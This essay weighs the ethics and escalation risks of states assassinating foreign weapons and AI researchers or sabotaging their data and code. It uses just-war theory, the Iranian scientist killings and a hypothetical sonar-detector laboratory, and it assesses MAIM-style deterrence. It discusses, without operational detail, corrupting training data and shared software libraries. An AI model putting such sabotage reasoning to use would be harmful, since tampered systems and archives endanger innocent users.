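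Munitions workers are civilians, but traditional theories of just war often count them as legitimate targets, perhaps only while they are at work, as Jeff McMahan points out in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004). A scientist who designs a weapon arguably contributes more to it than a worker who assembles it. In *Assassination* (2014), an article about nuclear scientists, Tamar Meisels weighs the unclear status of munitions workers against the moral case against assassination and concludes that scientists who help to make weapons may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm.

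People are "liable" to attack, in the sense McMahan explains in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, if they have lost the right not to be attacked for a certain purpose through their own actions. The attack must be necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it. Attacking a liable person does not wrong that person. Being liable differs from deserving to die, because a liable person loses protection only against harm that achieves something.

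McMahan contrasts liability with a weaker justification, the lesser evil. Killing someone who hasn't forfeited any rights may still be permissible if it prevents something much worse, but the killers wrong that person and owe compensation.

The strongest case for killing a weapons scientist is based on liability and has four premises:

- Threat: the project threatens grave and wrongful harm.
- Responsibility: the scientist knowingly contributes to the threat.
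- Effect: killing the scientist would avert the harm.
- No milder means: nothing less harmful would avert it.

A defender of civilian immunity would object that a scientist at home in bed threatens nobody. McMahan answers this kind of objection with an invented case. A man implants a device in an innocent woman's brain, which makes her try to kill a stranger. An accident then leaves the man helpless on a respirator. The stranger can survive only by shooting the woman or escaping in a car that needs the respirator's battery. McMahan thinks the stranger should take the battery, although the man now threatens nobody, because the man is responsible for the fact that someone must die.

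A weapons scientist may resemble the man on the respirator, since both have helped to create a threat that someone else will carry out. But AI research is rarely as clear as McMahan's case, in which the attack is already under way, one man is responsible for all of it, and the stranger knows both facts.

### When the threat is a forecast

People normally become liable only through what they have already done. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, argues that punishing someone who has not committed a crime is unjust, even to prevent a future one. He thinks similar reasoning best explains the views of classical writers such as Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, on preventive defence. Reichberg and Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, use Grotius to criticize the attacks on Iran in June 2025. They emphasize his warning that fear of suffering a wrong is the strongest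 incentive to commit one.

But McMahan does not think that a threat has to be imminent. Suppose someone is seriously considering a murder, which raises the intended victim's risk from almost zero to 10%. If killing the person considering murder now were the only way to remove the risk, McMahan sees no reason why the innocent victim should have to bear it. Considering murder is already wrong and has already made the victim less safe.

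An uncertain forecast therefore does not rule out liability. Anyone defending a killing has to show what wrong the scientist has already done. Helping a government build a bomb for a war of aggression would qualify. Developing a submarine detector might not, because a country can use one to guard its own coast. The detector threatens wrongful harm if the government plans to use it in an unjust attack, such as a first strike on a rival's missile submarines, but the researchers may not know about the plan.

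McMahan also considers soldiers who are in their barracks while their government secretly plans an unjust war. He thinks they can be liable to preventive attack if they chose to join the armed forces, would fight if ordered, and will soon receive the order. A researcher at the sonar laboratory also chose the job. But soldiers promise to obey, and McMahan relies on the long record of soldiers fighting when told to. Nobody has a comparable record of what governments do with submarine detectors, or of how many researchers would stay once they learned of an aggressive plan.

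A killing can be wrong even if the killer reasonably believed there was a threat. McMahan imagines an actor hired to surprise a fan of horror films by pretending to be a murderer. The fan believes the attack is real and shoots the actor. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor was liable to be killed, since he threatened no one. The fan may deserve no blame, but he has killed someone who had not lost his right not to be killed. Similarly, a state that killed a researcher over a weapon that never existed would wrong the researcher, however good its intelligence seemed.

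Dual-use research makes such mistakes more likely. In *Science Under the Gun*, Garren (2016), a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, considers a biologist who studies a lethal disease that someone else could quickly turn into a weapon. Garren would allow other states to monitor the biologist but not to kill him without evidence that he intends harm. The same argument would protect most people who build models for protein design, since one model might help design both a treatment and a toxin.

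Garren also asks who should judge whether a foreign government is dangerous. When Iranian scientists were killed between 2010 and 2012, the United States and Israel regarded Iran as an aggressive regime. Iran could have said the same of them, citing the American invasion of Iraq and Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria. If every state may kill scientists whenever it judges a rival to be dangerous, the rule restrains nobody. The problem is worse for AI, where even the general danger is in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build general AI could dominate the rest. A detector would give a country a much narrower advantage than general AI would.

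### Small and shared contributions

McMahan thinks some civilians can be legitimate targets. His example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the American government to organize a coup in Guatemala in 1954. The new regime then returned land to the company. He thinks the executives were at least as responsible as the soldiers who carried out the coup, and that attacking them would have been permissible if it had stopped the coup as effectively as attacking the soldiers.

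This could make far too many people liable, since voters and taxpayers also contribute to what their governments do. McMahan replies that responsibility comes in degrees. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on how serious the threat is, how much harm the attack does and how responsible the target is. Most civilians contribute so little that a military attack on them would be wholly disproportionate.

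The same reply applies to most AI researchers. Someone who publishes a better method for training neural networks may slightly improve thousands of systems, one of which is a weapon. McMahan thinks that even a driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of her own can be liable to defensive attack, because driving has a known risk of killing someone. The researcher's case is different, even if publishing a method also has known risks. The driver's car is about to hit someone, whereas the method becomes dangerous only if other people later decide to misuse it. The researcher would bear at most a very small share of the responsibility.

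A more serious problem is that the person most responsible for a program may not be the person whose loss would delay it most. Suppose the director of the sonar laboratory knows that the navy wants the detector for a first strike, while a junior engineer believes it is meant for tracking fishing boats. The director has done more to become liable, but another administrator could replace him in a month. The engineer is the only one who knows that a hydrophone's hum has spoiled the recordings. Killing her would delay the program longer, so a saboteur who chose targets by delay would choose her, even though she has little or no responsibility for the threat.

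Israel claimed that the scientists it killed in June 2025 met both requirements. The Lieber Institute quotes the Israeli military's statement that all of them were "key factors" in developing Iranian nuclear weapons, and that their deaths were a significant blow to Iran. If that was true, the case for targeting them was much stronger than the case for targeting typical AI researchers. But a scientist can be important to a program without knowing what the government will do with the result, and Israel has published little evidence of either the scientists' importance or their knowledge.

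Military rank does not settle the question either. Tikvah's *The Moral and Legal Case for Killing an Iranian Nuclear Scientist* (2020), in which the writer Richard Kemp defends the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, emphasizes that Fakhrizadeh was a brigadier general, not a civilian. McMahan would not accept rank as a sufficient reason, because he argues that a soldier who enters a foreign base in peacetime and attacks someone in uniform wrongs the victim, even if the attacker is following orders. Fakhrizadeh's leadership of Iran's earlier weapons effort is a better argument for his liability, because it concerns what he did.

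### Effect and milder means

On McMahan's account, nobody is liable to be killed if killing them achieves nothing, so evidence about effectiveness matters morally as well as strategically. The killings of scientists in Iran probably caused some delay, but nobody knows how much. Even a long delay averts a harm only if something else changes in the meantime, for example if the government signs a treaty or loses power, or if its rival builds quieter submarines. Otherwise the killing only postpones the harm.

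It is also hard to show that nothing milder would work. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) describes past plots as acts of desperation by countries that saw no military or diplomatic way to deal with a threat to their existence. A government that desperate may overlook alternatives. In the sonar case, the rival could make its submarines quieter, offer the researchers better jobs or negotiate limits on how either side uses detectors.

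Defenders of targeted killing can reasonably reply that arrest is sometimes impossible. A criticism published by the Israeli security think tank INSS (2024) disputes the view of Michael Walzer, the best-known modern theorist of just war, that fighters are immune while off duty. The critic argues that police can arrest a partisan who is drinking in a pub, but Israel can't arrest a Hezbollah member in a Beirut café. Killing him there might also endanger fewer civilians than bombing his headquarters. A rival state could not arrest the sonar researchers either, but it might have options other than killing them. If deleting their recordings would delay the program just as long, killing them would be unnecessary, and on McMahan's account they would not be liable to be killed.

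### Counting expected deaths

Some defenders rely less on the scientist's responsibility than on the number of lives at stake. Geopolitical Futures' *The Utility and Morality of Assassination* argues that killing one person is a moral imperative if it might save thousands. That condition is too weak, because almost any killing might save thousands. The argument also has to account for how likely the killing is to save them.

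Suppose that, without interference, a program has a 10% chance of causing 10,000 deaths. Killing a scientist would delay it, and the delay has a 5% chance of averting those deaths if they would otherwise occur. The expected number of deaths averted is

0.10 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 50.

The calculation also has to subtract the deaths the killing causes. Suppose the attack kills the scientist and two relatives, and there is a 20% chance of retaliation that kills 100 people, or 20 expected deaths. The net result is 50 − 3 − 20, or 27 fewer deaths. All these figures are invented. The table gives the result if either of the first two estimates is wrong by a factor of ten.

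| Chance that the program causes the deaths | Chance that the delay averts them | Expected deaths averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50 | 27 fewer deaths |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 18 more deaths |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5 | 18 more deaths |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 22.5 more deaths |
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 477 fewer deaths |

Errors this large are realistic. After the war of June 2025, officials' estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to many years, even though they had decades of intelligence to draw on. For a new kind of AI program, there are no past cases from which to calculate a 10% chance of disaster. The errors are also likely to make killing seem more justified than it is. A government that examines many foreign programs and attacks the one that seems most dangerous will tend to pick one whose danger it has overestimated.

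The calculation also leaves out the good that the program might do. Suppose the same work would lead to a treatment that saves 200 lives a year, and the killing delays it by six months. Then 100 people would die because of the delay, twice the number the killing was expected to save. A protein model may well have such benefits, though a warhead design does not.

If the scientist is not liable, reducing the total number of deaths would not be enough to justify the killing. McMahan thinks that intentionally killing people who aren't liable must save substantially more lives than it takes, and that speculative harms must be discounted for their uncertainty. He concludes that only a nearly apocalyptic threat could justify a preventive war by this standard. A single killing does much less harm than a war, so the threat would not have to be as large. McMahan doesn't say how many lives count as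 "substantially" more. If the ratio were ten to one, the estimate in the first row would meet the standard, but the next three would not.

### Why many reject the sum

Garren shows that if only the number of lives saved mattered, a government could justify killing scientists' spouses and children whenever killing the scientists did not frighten their colleagues enough. It could also justify killing students who planned to become nuclear scientists. In the example above, a government might expect to avert the same 50 deaths by killing the scientist's daughter, which would then be equally justified, though almost everyone thinks it would be murder.

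A defender can reply that the scientist, unlike the daughter, is liable. That is a good answer, but the defender who gives it drops the claim that the sum alone justifies the killing and must again prove the scientist's responsibility.

Walzer gives civilians stronger protection. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) describes his position that fighters may deliberately attack only other fighters, and that any unintended harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military objective. In his view, people lose their immunity by becoming dangerous to others, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Walzer would allow an exception in a "supreme emergency", but a submarine detector is very unlikely to create one.

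McMahan objects that this line between fighters and civilians is hard to defend. An army doctor who returns wounded soldiers to combat contributes to the war, and soldiers in peacetime threaten nobody. One response is that a clear line saves lives even if it does not match what each person has done. McMahan rejects this as a justification for killing, because it makes a person's moral status depend on what is useful for everyone else.

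The two philosophers disagree less in practice than their theories suggest. McMahan thinks fighters can rarely tell which civilians are responsible for an unjust war, so they should normally presume civilians are innocent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most "revisionists", who share his doubts about the moral basis of the laws of war, would leave those laws largely unchanged. Under either theory, it should therefore be wrong to attack a researcher at a secret AI laboratory without unusually good evidence.

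Getting such evidence would require something like a trial. *Assassination and Targeted Killing* (Gross, 2006) argues that killing named civilians without due process is murder. Gross has suggested judicial review or trials in the accused's absence, though he accepts Meisels's point that courts would struggle to do either consistently. In a case against an AI researcher, a court would also have to rule on what a future system could do and how a foreign government would use it.

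The most appealing argument against strict immunity is that an assassination might prevent a war. Providence (2020), an American magazine about religion and foreign policy, reports that some people hesitated to condemn the killing of Fakhrizadeh outright because it might have saved lives and avoided a larger conflict. Garren replies that this argument works only if the war itself would be justified. A state with no right to start a war does not gain a right to kill by choosing something less destructive. Otherwise, a government could justify almost anything by threatening to do something worse.

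### Is corrupting data or code milder?

Damaging files normally involves no intention to kill, so it avoids the strongest objections to assassination. Liability also comes in degrees. McMahan thinks taxpayers who are not appropriate targets for military force might still be liable to the effects of some economic sanctions. By the same reasoning, a researcher who knowingly makes a small contribution to an unjust threat might be liable to lose a year's work but not to be killed.

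Walzer's views may also allow this. Garren reports that Walzer accepts embargoes and no-fly zones against a brutal regime that seems likely to become aggressive again, even when war would be wrong. Damaging a weapons laboratory's files could be another such measure. Garren disagrees. He counts cyberattacks as uses of force, which he thinks a state may begin only in response to an attack or an imminent threat. His rule is clear, but it seems too strict for the mildest cases. He allows monitoring, and a state can hardly monitor a secret laboratory without intruding on it. Deleting one file during that intrusion does not seem to require the same justification as a bombing.

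Corruption is harder to defend than deletion because it works by deception. The researchers may assure their navy in good faith that a faulty detector is safe, and sailors who had nothing to do with the laboratory may die as a result. If the government later discovers the fault, it may punish innocent employees for sabotage.

Suppose the saboteur instead tampers with a shared library, causing a medical model that uses it to miss one extra tumour in every 10,000 scans. Over a million scans, the model would miss 100 extra tumours. If half of those patients die as a result, the sabotage has killed 50 people, as many as the assassination was expected to save. The saboteur did not intend these deaths, but none of the patients was responsible for the weapon. Even a lesser-evil justification would require the sabotage to save more people than it killed.

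Other scientists also depend on data and materials that a state might damage. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, describes the losses at the Pasteur Institute of Iran, a public health centre founded in 1920, during the war of 2026. They included irreplaceable biological collections and the national reference laboratories for cholera and tuberculosis. Bombs caused this damage, but a saboteur who corrupted a shared scientific archive could harm research in many more countries. Scientists who expected more such sabotage would have good reason to stop sharing their data.

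### Reversibility, warning and who bears the risk

These objections apply much more strongly to some acts of sabotage than to others. A defender of milder sabotage can rank the options by how fully the victim can recover, whether anyone discovers the sabotage in time to prevent further harm, and who might suffer.

| Act | Can the victim recover? | Does the victim know? | Who bears the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
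| Deleting recordings that have a backup | Yes, often within days | Usually at once | The laboratory |
| Deleting the only copy | Perhaps never | Usually soon | The laboratory and anyone else who needs the recordings |
| Corrupting the laboratory's own software | Mostly, after discovery | Not until someone finds the fault | The researchers, then anyone who relies on the detector |
| Corrupting a shared library or archive | Only in part | Not until someone finds the fault | Users around the world |
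| Killing a researcher | No | At once | The researcher, relatives and bystanders |

Reversible damage is easier to justify partly because the victim can be compensated. McMahan gives the example of stealing insulin to save someone in a diabetic coma. The theft is justified, but the thief still owes the owner for the insulin. A state that deletes a laboratory's files could later pay for the lost work, whereas it can hardly compensate a dead scientist. But a state that keeps its sabotage secret will not pay anyone, so secrecy removes part of the reason damage to data is easier to justify.

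Sabotage meant only to cause delay can still work if the saboteur reveals it before the system is used. If a saboteur revealed the corruption before the navy installed the detector, the laboratory would still lose time checking its work, but no ship would rely on a false result. A saboteur who wants the detector to fail at sea can't give this warning without defeating the purpose, so they have to accept the danger to everyone who trusts it.

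Warnings do much less to justify killing. A scientist who could safely resign but kept working after a threat like Israel's to Iranian scientists would know more about the danger of the work, and might be somewhat more responsible for it. But a government can't take away people's rights merely by announcing that it will kill them. Some scientists may also be unable to leave because their own government would punish them, and McMahan thinks such pressure reduces responsibility.

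A saboteur may also be obliged to accept more danger or difficulty to spare outsiders. McMahan argues that in the 1991 war over Kuwait, the forces fighting Iraq may have been obliged to take greater risks to spare conscripts, who were less responsible than Iraq's elite volunteers. If soldiers should take risks for enemy conscripts, a saboteur should do at least as much for hospital patients. The saboteur should not endanger the other users of a public software library merely because tampering with it may be easier than getting into the sonar laboratory.

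The criteria can conflict. Deleting the only copy of the recordings may be permanent but obvious, while a hidden fault in the training software may be easy to repair once someone finds it. Planting the fault would be milder if the researchers were certain to find it before anyone used the detector, but if the navy might take the detector to sea first, deletion would be milder, even though the recordings would be lost.

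## Does this kind of sabotage raise the risk of escalation?

Whether sabotage prevents more harm than it causes depends partly on how the victim responds. Secretly damaging data or code is probably less likely to start a war than bombing a laboratory, because the victim may not notice the damage or may prefer to say nothing. Killing researchers is riskier. Iran did not go to war over the secret killings of its scientists, but it seems to have sought revenge in kind, and it expanded its nuclear program afterwards.

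Threats of sabotage could also reduce conflict by persuading states to give up dangerous projects, but they are unlikely to work against small AI programs, which outsiders can hardly see.

### Why secret attacks might be safer than bombing

A government whose laboratory has been bombed has to respond in public. Everyone can see the damage and usually knows who caused it, so doing nothing looks weak. A government that discovers a corrupted dataset can instead repair the damage quietly, blame a technical fault or retaliate later in secret.

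Even a denial that nobody believes can help both sides avoid a confrontation. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The US government knew but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have increased the pressure to fight the Soviet Union openly.

Iran's first response to Stuxnet, the malware that broke its centrifuges, was similarly restrained. In November 2010 Iran's president admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges, and the country did not respond with military force. Fast16, malware that falsified simulations of nuclear explosions, may have drawn no response at all, since its victims apparently blamed a new version of the simulation software.

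Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis, give some further support. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, reports that players acting for the United States and China have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects but stopped neither. The paper calls this dynamic stable but warns that the evidence comes from a small number of games. Players may also be calmer than real leaders, who would have to answer to their generals for a national humiliation.

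### Why killing researchers might be worse

A government can quietly restore a file, but it can hardly hide the death of a well-known scientist from relatives, colleagues and students. The political scientists Jordan and Whitlark argue in the Georgia Tech article that attacks on scientists can cause public outrage and calls for retaliation, especially if people see the victims as civilians and martyrs. The victims' government may then gain support at home and put more effort into the weapons program.

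Iran has publicly honoured its dead scientists. In 2014 a museum in Tehran displayed the wrecked cars in which four of them had died. On the second day of the Twelve-Day War in June 2025, posters of nuclear scientists hung in the city's streets.

A killing also humiliates the security services that failed to prevent it. The attackers who killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 used a remotely operated machine gun smuggled into Iran. Officials embarrassed by such a failure have a personal reason to want revenge, regardless of how much the scientist's death set back the program.

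Campaigns against people also have no obvious end. An attacker can run out of important buildings to bomb, but Jordan and Whitlark note that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. If killing a program's leaders does not stop it, the attacker can move on to their deputies and then to technicians. Israel's campaign had widened to laboratory workers by 2026.

Attackers can also stop hiding their role over time. Israel did not claim the early killings, but it immediately claimed those of June 2025. Once an attacker claims a killing, the victim's government can no longer avoid a confrontation by pretending not to know who did it.

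Even if each secret attack is safer than a bombing, a long campaign of them may not be. Suppose that a bombing has a 20% chance of starting a war and each secret attack a 3% chance. After n secret attacks, the chance that at least one has started a war is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ,

which reaches 22% after eight attacks. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that each attack carries the same risk. The risk may rise as the victim loses patience, or fall as both sides get used to the attacks.

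### What Iran did in response

Iran has often responded to attacks in kind. In February 2012, a month after an attack killed another Iranian scientist, attackers targeted Israeli embassy staff in India and Georgia. The bomb in India wounded a diplomat's wife and resembled those used against Iranian scientists. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

In October 2024 Israeli authorities announced the arrest of seven residents of East Jerusalem, whom they accused of plotting to kill an Israeli nuclear scientist on Iran's behalf. The plot may have been a response to the killings of Iranian scientists, but the two countries had exchanged missile fire by then, so the killings may not have been the main motive. Iran's strike on the Weizmann Institute in June 2025 may also have been a response to the killings, but Iran was firing at many other targets in Israel then.

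Sabotage through software may also have provoked retaliation. Between 2011 and 2013, cyberattacks made the websites of American banks unavailable to customers, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks. Stuxnet is one likely motive, but another may also have been that the United States was cutting Iranian banks off from the world's financial system.

In the most recent example, Iran declared American university campuses in the Middle East "legitimate targets" in March 2026, after claiming that American and Israeli strikes had hit several of its universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Iran ceasefire brings hope after university attacks ‘normalised’* (2026). If Iran meant to deter further strikes, it failed, because a strike hit Sharif University of Technology on 6 April. By 8 April, Al Jazeera had counted 30 damaged Iranian universities.

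Iran was responding to open bombing, so its declaration is weak evidence of how a state would respond to secret sabotage. But it does show how easily an enemy can adopt its attacker's justification. Mayssoun Sukarieh, who teaches international development at King's College London, told Times Higher Education that if links to military research make Iranian universities targets, the same logic applies to every American and Israeli university. Many of the people who build specialized AI systems work at universities, so a state that attacks them abroad would endanger its own.

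### Did the attacks harden Iran's resolve?

The best evidence for Jordan and Whitlark's argument is what Iran did after Fakhrizadeh's death. Within days, its parliament passed a law ordering the country to enrich uranium to 20 percent, and to restrict inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran had done both within three months. In April 2021, two days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, it announced that it would enrich to 60 percent.

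The timing suggests that the attacks helped Iranians who wanted to go further. But members of parliament had introduced the law before Fakhrizadeh died, and its stated aim was to get sanctions lifted. His death probably made it easier to pass. Iran also had other reasons to expand enrichment. Jordan and Whitlark themselves say Iran lost allies and air defences in the year or so before June 2025, and suggest that its leaders may have seen a larger nuclear program as their best remaining option. When the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declared Iran in breach of its obligations that month, Iran responded by announcing a third enrichment site, so diplomatic pressure could provoke it too.

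A more determined government does not always have a stronger program. Iran could order more enrichment within a week, but it could not replace a warhead designer that quickly. The killings may therefore have delayed warhead design and sped up enrichment.

Iran's cooperation with inspectors has suffered too. The law that its parliament passed just after the Twelve-Day War made cooperation depend on the safety of Iran's scientists as well as its nuclear sites, so the killing of scientists became a formal reason to keep inspectors out. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the agency's governors demanded more information about its uranium. Bombing and renewed sanctions probably damaged cooperation more than the killings did.

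None of the killings between 2007 and 2020 led directly to open war, but they may have contributed to one over time. Sabotage may have encouraged Iran to enrich more uranium, and the larger stock may then have helped persuade Israel to attack in 2025. Nobody can show that Iran would have stopped at a lower level without the sabotage, especially since the United States had already left the 2015 nuclear agreement.

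### The American inquiry into dead and missing scientists

States may also blame one another for deaths that no foreign government caused. In April 2026 the FBI began looking for connections between the deaths or disappearances of at least ten people associated with sensitive American research. It has not announced any evidence of foreign involvement.

The inquiry grew out of press reports and online speculation. In a letter to the FBI on 20 April, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it was investigating "unconfirmed public reporting". The letter's footnotes cite mainly the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*. The committee asked for a briefing because, if the reports were accurate, the deaths might be a grave threat to national security. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said his agency would look for links to classified information or foreign actors (Fortune, 2026).

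Some politicians went further. James Comer, the committee's chairman, suggested foreign interference, and his colleague Eric Burlison said the cases had "all the hallmarks of a foreign operation", according to Island Times. Burlison mentioned China, Russia and Iran as possible lines of inquiry, but neither man offered proof.

Los Angeles Times' *FBI probes cases of missing or dead scientists* (2026) reported that there was no evidence connecting the cases, which were spread over four years. In one case, prosecutors had already charged a man with murder. IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link* reported that the FBI had found no evidence of organized wrongdoing. At the end of April, President Trump said there was "not much of a connection" and promised a full report, according to LatestLY.

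The Pentagon told Congress that it had no active national security investigation into any missing person who had been cleared for its most secret programs. IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Deadline Passes With No FBI Answers* reports that Comer and Burlison replied that this left many questions unanswered, and that the list of names grew from 10 to 13. In August an autopsy on one of the people could not determine the manner of death, and the FBI was still investigating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inconclusive autopsy adds to mystery of Los Alamos lab worker found dead* (2026). An inconclusive finding like this can prolong suspicion even though it does not support it.

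The list looks less surprising given how many people could have been on it. CBS News reports that the facilities involved employ more than 20,000 people, many of them in administrative and support jobs without access to secrets. If 0.3% of them die each year, an assumed but plausible rate for people of working age, there would be about 60 deaths a year, or 240 over four years. Anyone who searches through that many deaths will find some that seem mysterious.

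Joseph Rodgers, the nuclear analyst who studied the damage to Iran's program, told CBS News that he would have been more suspicious if all the scientists had worked on one project or weapons system, but they belonged to different and only loosely connected organizations. The Iranian scientists who died in June 2025 would easily have met this better test. Several had worked on the same few parts of a warhead, and most died within days of one another.

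The United States did not retaliate against anyone, so suspicion alone need not lead to conflict. But when the two congressmen voiced their suspicions, no foreign government had threatened American scientists in general. If rivals were openly killing each other's AI researchers, officials would believe in a foreign plot much more readily and would find it harder to justify waiting for proof.

### When an ordinary failure looks like an attack

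Unexplained faults are far more common in laboratories than unexplained deaths. AI training runs fail, files become unreadable and promising models stop working on new data. Engineers who have been attacked before, as Iran's were with Stuxnet, may suspect sabotage when any of these things happens.

Suppose that the laboratory training a submarine detector has 50 ordinary failures a year and that a rival secretly causes one more. The laboratory's investigators recognize real sabotage 90% of the time, but they also wrongly blame sabotage for 10% of ordinary failures. In an average year they will report

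50 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 5.9

cases of sabotage, of which only 0.9, or about 15%, are real. They could demand stronger evidence before blaming anyone, but would then miss more of the real attacks.

Even if the rival stops all sabotage, the investigators will still report five cases a year, so the laboratory's government could easily conclude that the rival had broken a promise to stop.

The danger is greatest once the navy relies on the detector. A rival about to send submarines towards the coast would have good reason to disable it first, so if it fails by chance during a crisis, commanders may mistake the fault for the start of an attack and have only hours to decide how to respond. They would be more likely to make this mistake if they had found sabotage in the detector before, so sabotage could contribute to a war even after both sides believed it was over.

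Investigators who correctly detect sabotage may still blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. A third country could use this to turn two rivals against each other. The attacker's ability to deny responsibility makes secret sabotage safer when the victim wants to avoid a conflict, but more dangerous when the victim wants someone to blame.

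### Can threats of sabotage restrain a small program?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage is meant to discourage states from starting or continuing dangerous projects. If the threat works, states may have to carry out little actual sabotage.

Deterrence depends on whether the other side can see the forbidden act, whether the threat is believable, and whether a state that holds back has some assurance that it will be left alone. MIRI breaks the first two requirements into seven conditions and concludes that MAIM does not reliably meet them even for the largest AI projects. The table applies four of those conditions to the sonar laboratory as well.

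| Condition | Largest general projects, according to MIRI | Sonar laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| States can say clearly what they forbid | Difficult, because abilities grow gradually and in many fields at once | Easier, for example a detector that can find a certain class of submarine |
| Rivals can see a violation | Doubtful, because even developers find new abilities hard to predict | Very unlikely before sea trials |
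| Sabotage would stop the work | Doubtful, because developers can return to an earlier saved version | Doubtful, because copies of data and models are cheap |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful, because the prize might be world dominance | More likely, because the prize is smaller |

A specialized program's purpose is easier to define than superintelligence, and its government might give the program up in return for modest concessions. But nobody can enforce even a perfectly clear rule if they can't detect violations.

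Wildeford and Delaney argue that states may hide large AI projects underground or spread them over many sites, and that a rival who finds one may still misjudge how dangerous the system is. The sonar laboratory doesn't need to hide underground, because its few processors could just as well be used for civilian work such as sorting whale songs.

In an unsigned comment below their essay, a reader defending the MAIM paper accepts part of this point. The reader writes that states can watch and cripple projects that need a "vast centralization of compute". If future projects need less, the reader suggests, states that value being able to stop one another could agree to concentrate their computers anyway and report how many they have. That might work for projects that still need thousands of processors, but it would not reassure anyone about the sonar laboratory, because its staff could move all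 their official work to an inspected site and train a second detector on a machine under a desk.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that deterrence does not require exact limits or attribution. They observe that U.S. generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to find out where the limit is. They also argue that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if its developers could not tell who was responsible.

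The reply is more convincing for large projects. A company that might lose a data centre worth billions of dollars has reason to hesitate, whoever threatens it. The sonar laboratory risks losing only a few weeks' work, or perhaps a few months' if the fault is well hidden, and can try again cheaply. Its government also can't bargain with a saboteur it can't identify, and doesn't know which part of the work it would have to give up.

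Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. But the warning works only if the rival knows that it was sabotaged and why. Engineers who think their model is performing badly by chance learn nothing about another state's limits. The saboteur could announce what it had done, but it would give up the secrecy that made sabotage safer than bombing, and might reveal how it got into the laboratory.

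Sabotage that nobody notices is unlikely to provoke retaliation, but it doesn't deter anyone either. Making it obvious enough to deter others can provoke the public confrontation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

If sabotage fails to stop the work, the state behind it also comes under pressure to use harsher measures. MIRI distinguishes denial, which means making a project fail, from punishment, which means inflicting enough harm that success isn't worth it. Denial is usually more stable, but only if the threatened state expects its project to fail. If sabotage can only delay the project, the other state may have to threaten something else its rival values, such as unrelated industries or military bases. This could endanger far more people than the laboratory employs, even if the dispute is over only a few processors.

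Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could plausibly lead states to escalate too early or by mistake. They blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM, because states would be tempted to attack one another's projects with or without an agreed framework. Their answer is fair for superintelligence, where they expect the temptation to be overwhelming. But a submarine detector poses a narrower threat, so a state can more easily decide to build quieter submarines instead of sabotaging it.

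### Limits that rivals might accept

The simplest limit would be for governments to promise not to kill, injure or kidnap one another's researchers, or threaten them with violence. They would not have to agree on what each researcher was working on, and they could still offer one another's researchers better jobs. Each state would give up little, since most AI programs can replace most of their staff, and in return its own researchers would be safer.

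Such a promise would be hard to enforce because a state could break it and make a death look like an accident. Even a state that kept the promise might come under suspicion when a foreign researcher died. The two sides could agree to share police and medical findings after an unexplained death, but a government that wanted to believe in a plot might not trust the findings.

Exempting civilian research would protect data and equipment as well as people, but the states would have to agree on what counts as civilian. India and Pakistan set a loose precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992. The agreement covers whatever is on the lists, so the two governments don't have to settle what each installation is for.

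States would find it harder to draw up a list of AI laboratories. A state would not want to reveal a secret laboratory just to protect it, and it could put a civilian name on a military one. American and Israeli claims about military research at Iranian universities show how quickly states could come to dispute whether a laboratory is civilian. States could more easily agree not to corrupt the scientific archives and software libraries that everyone uses, because these are already public and corrupting them would hurt the saboteur's own scientists.

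Inspection could address the fear that leads to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Both ideas suit large facilities. But inspectors would learn almost nothing by counting the sonar laboratory's processors, and no government could convincingly promise not to keep a spare copy of the laboratory's recordings on a portable drive.

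MIRI points out that the argument for inspection can be circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when the threat applies. MIRI prefers limits on earlier and more visible steps, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Such limits could restrain the largest projects, but any threshold that allowed ordinary business would be far too high to cover the sonar laboratory.

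After training a submarine detector, a navy has to install hydrophones over a wide area and test the detector at sea, where other countries can watch its ships. Two rivals could therefore leave each other's research alone and agree to keep such equipment out of the waters where the other's missile submarines patrol. They would still have to worry about hydrophones on drones or fishing boats. A protein design program has no such visible step, because a laboratory can make and test a dangerous molecule indoors.

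Anyone inspecting a small program would have to examine its data and talk to its staff. The sonar laboratory would fear revealing to inspectors which submarines it had recorded, and a state that expected its scientists to be killed if their names became known would not let inspectors interview them. Iran has already made its cooperation depend on its scientists' safety. Rivals who want inspections may therefore have to stop threatening researchers first.
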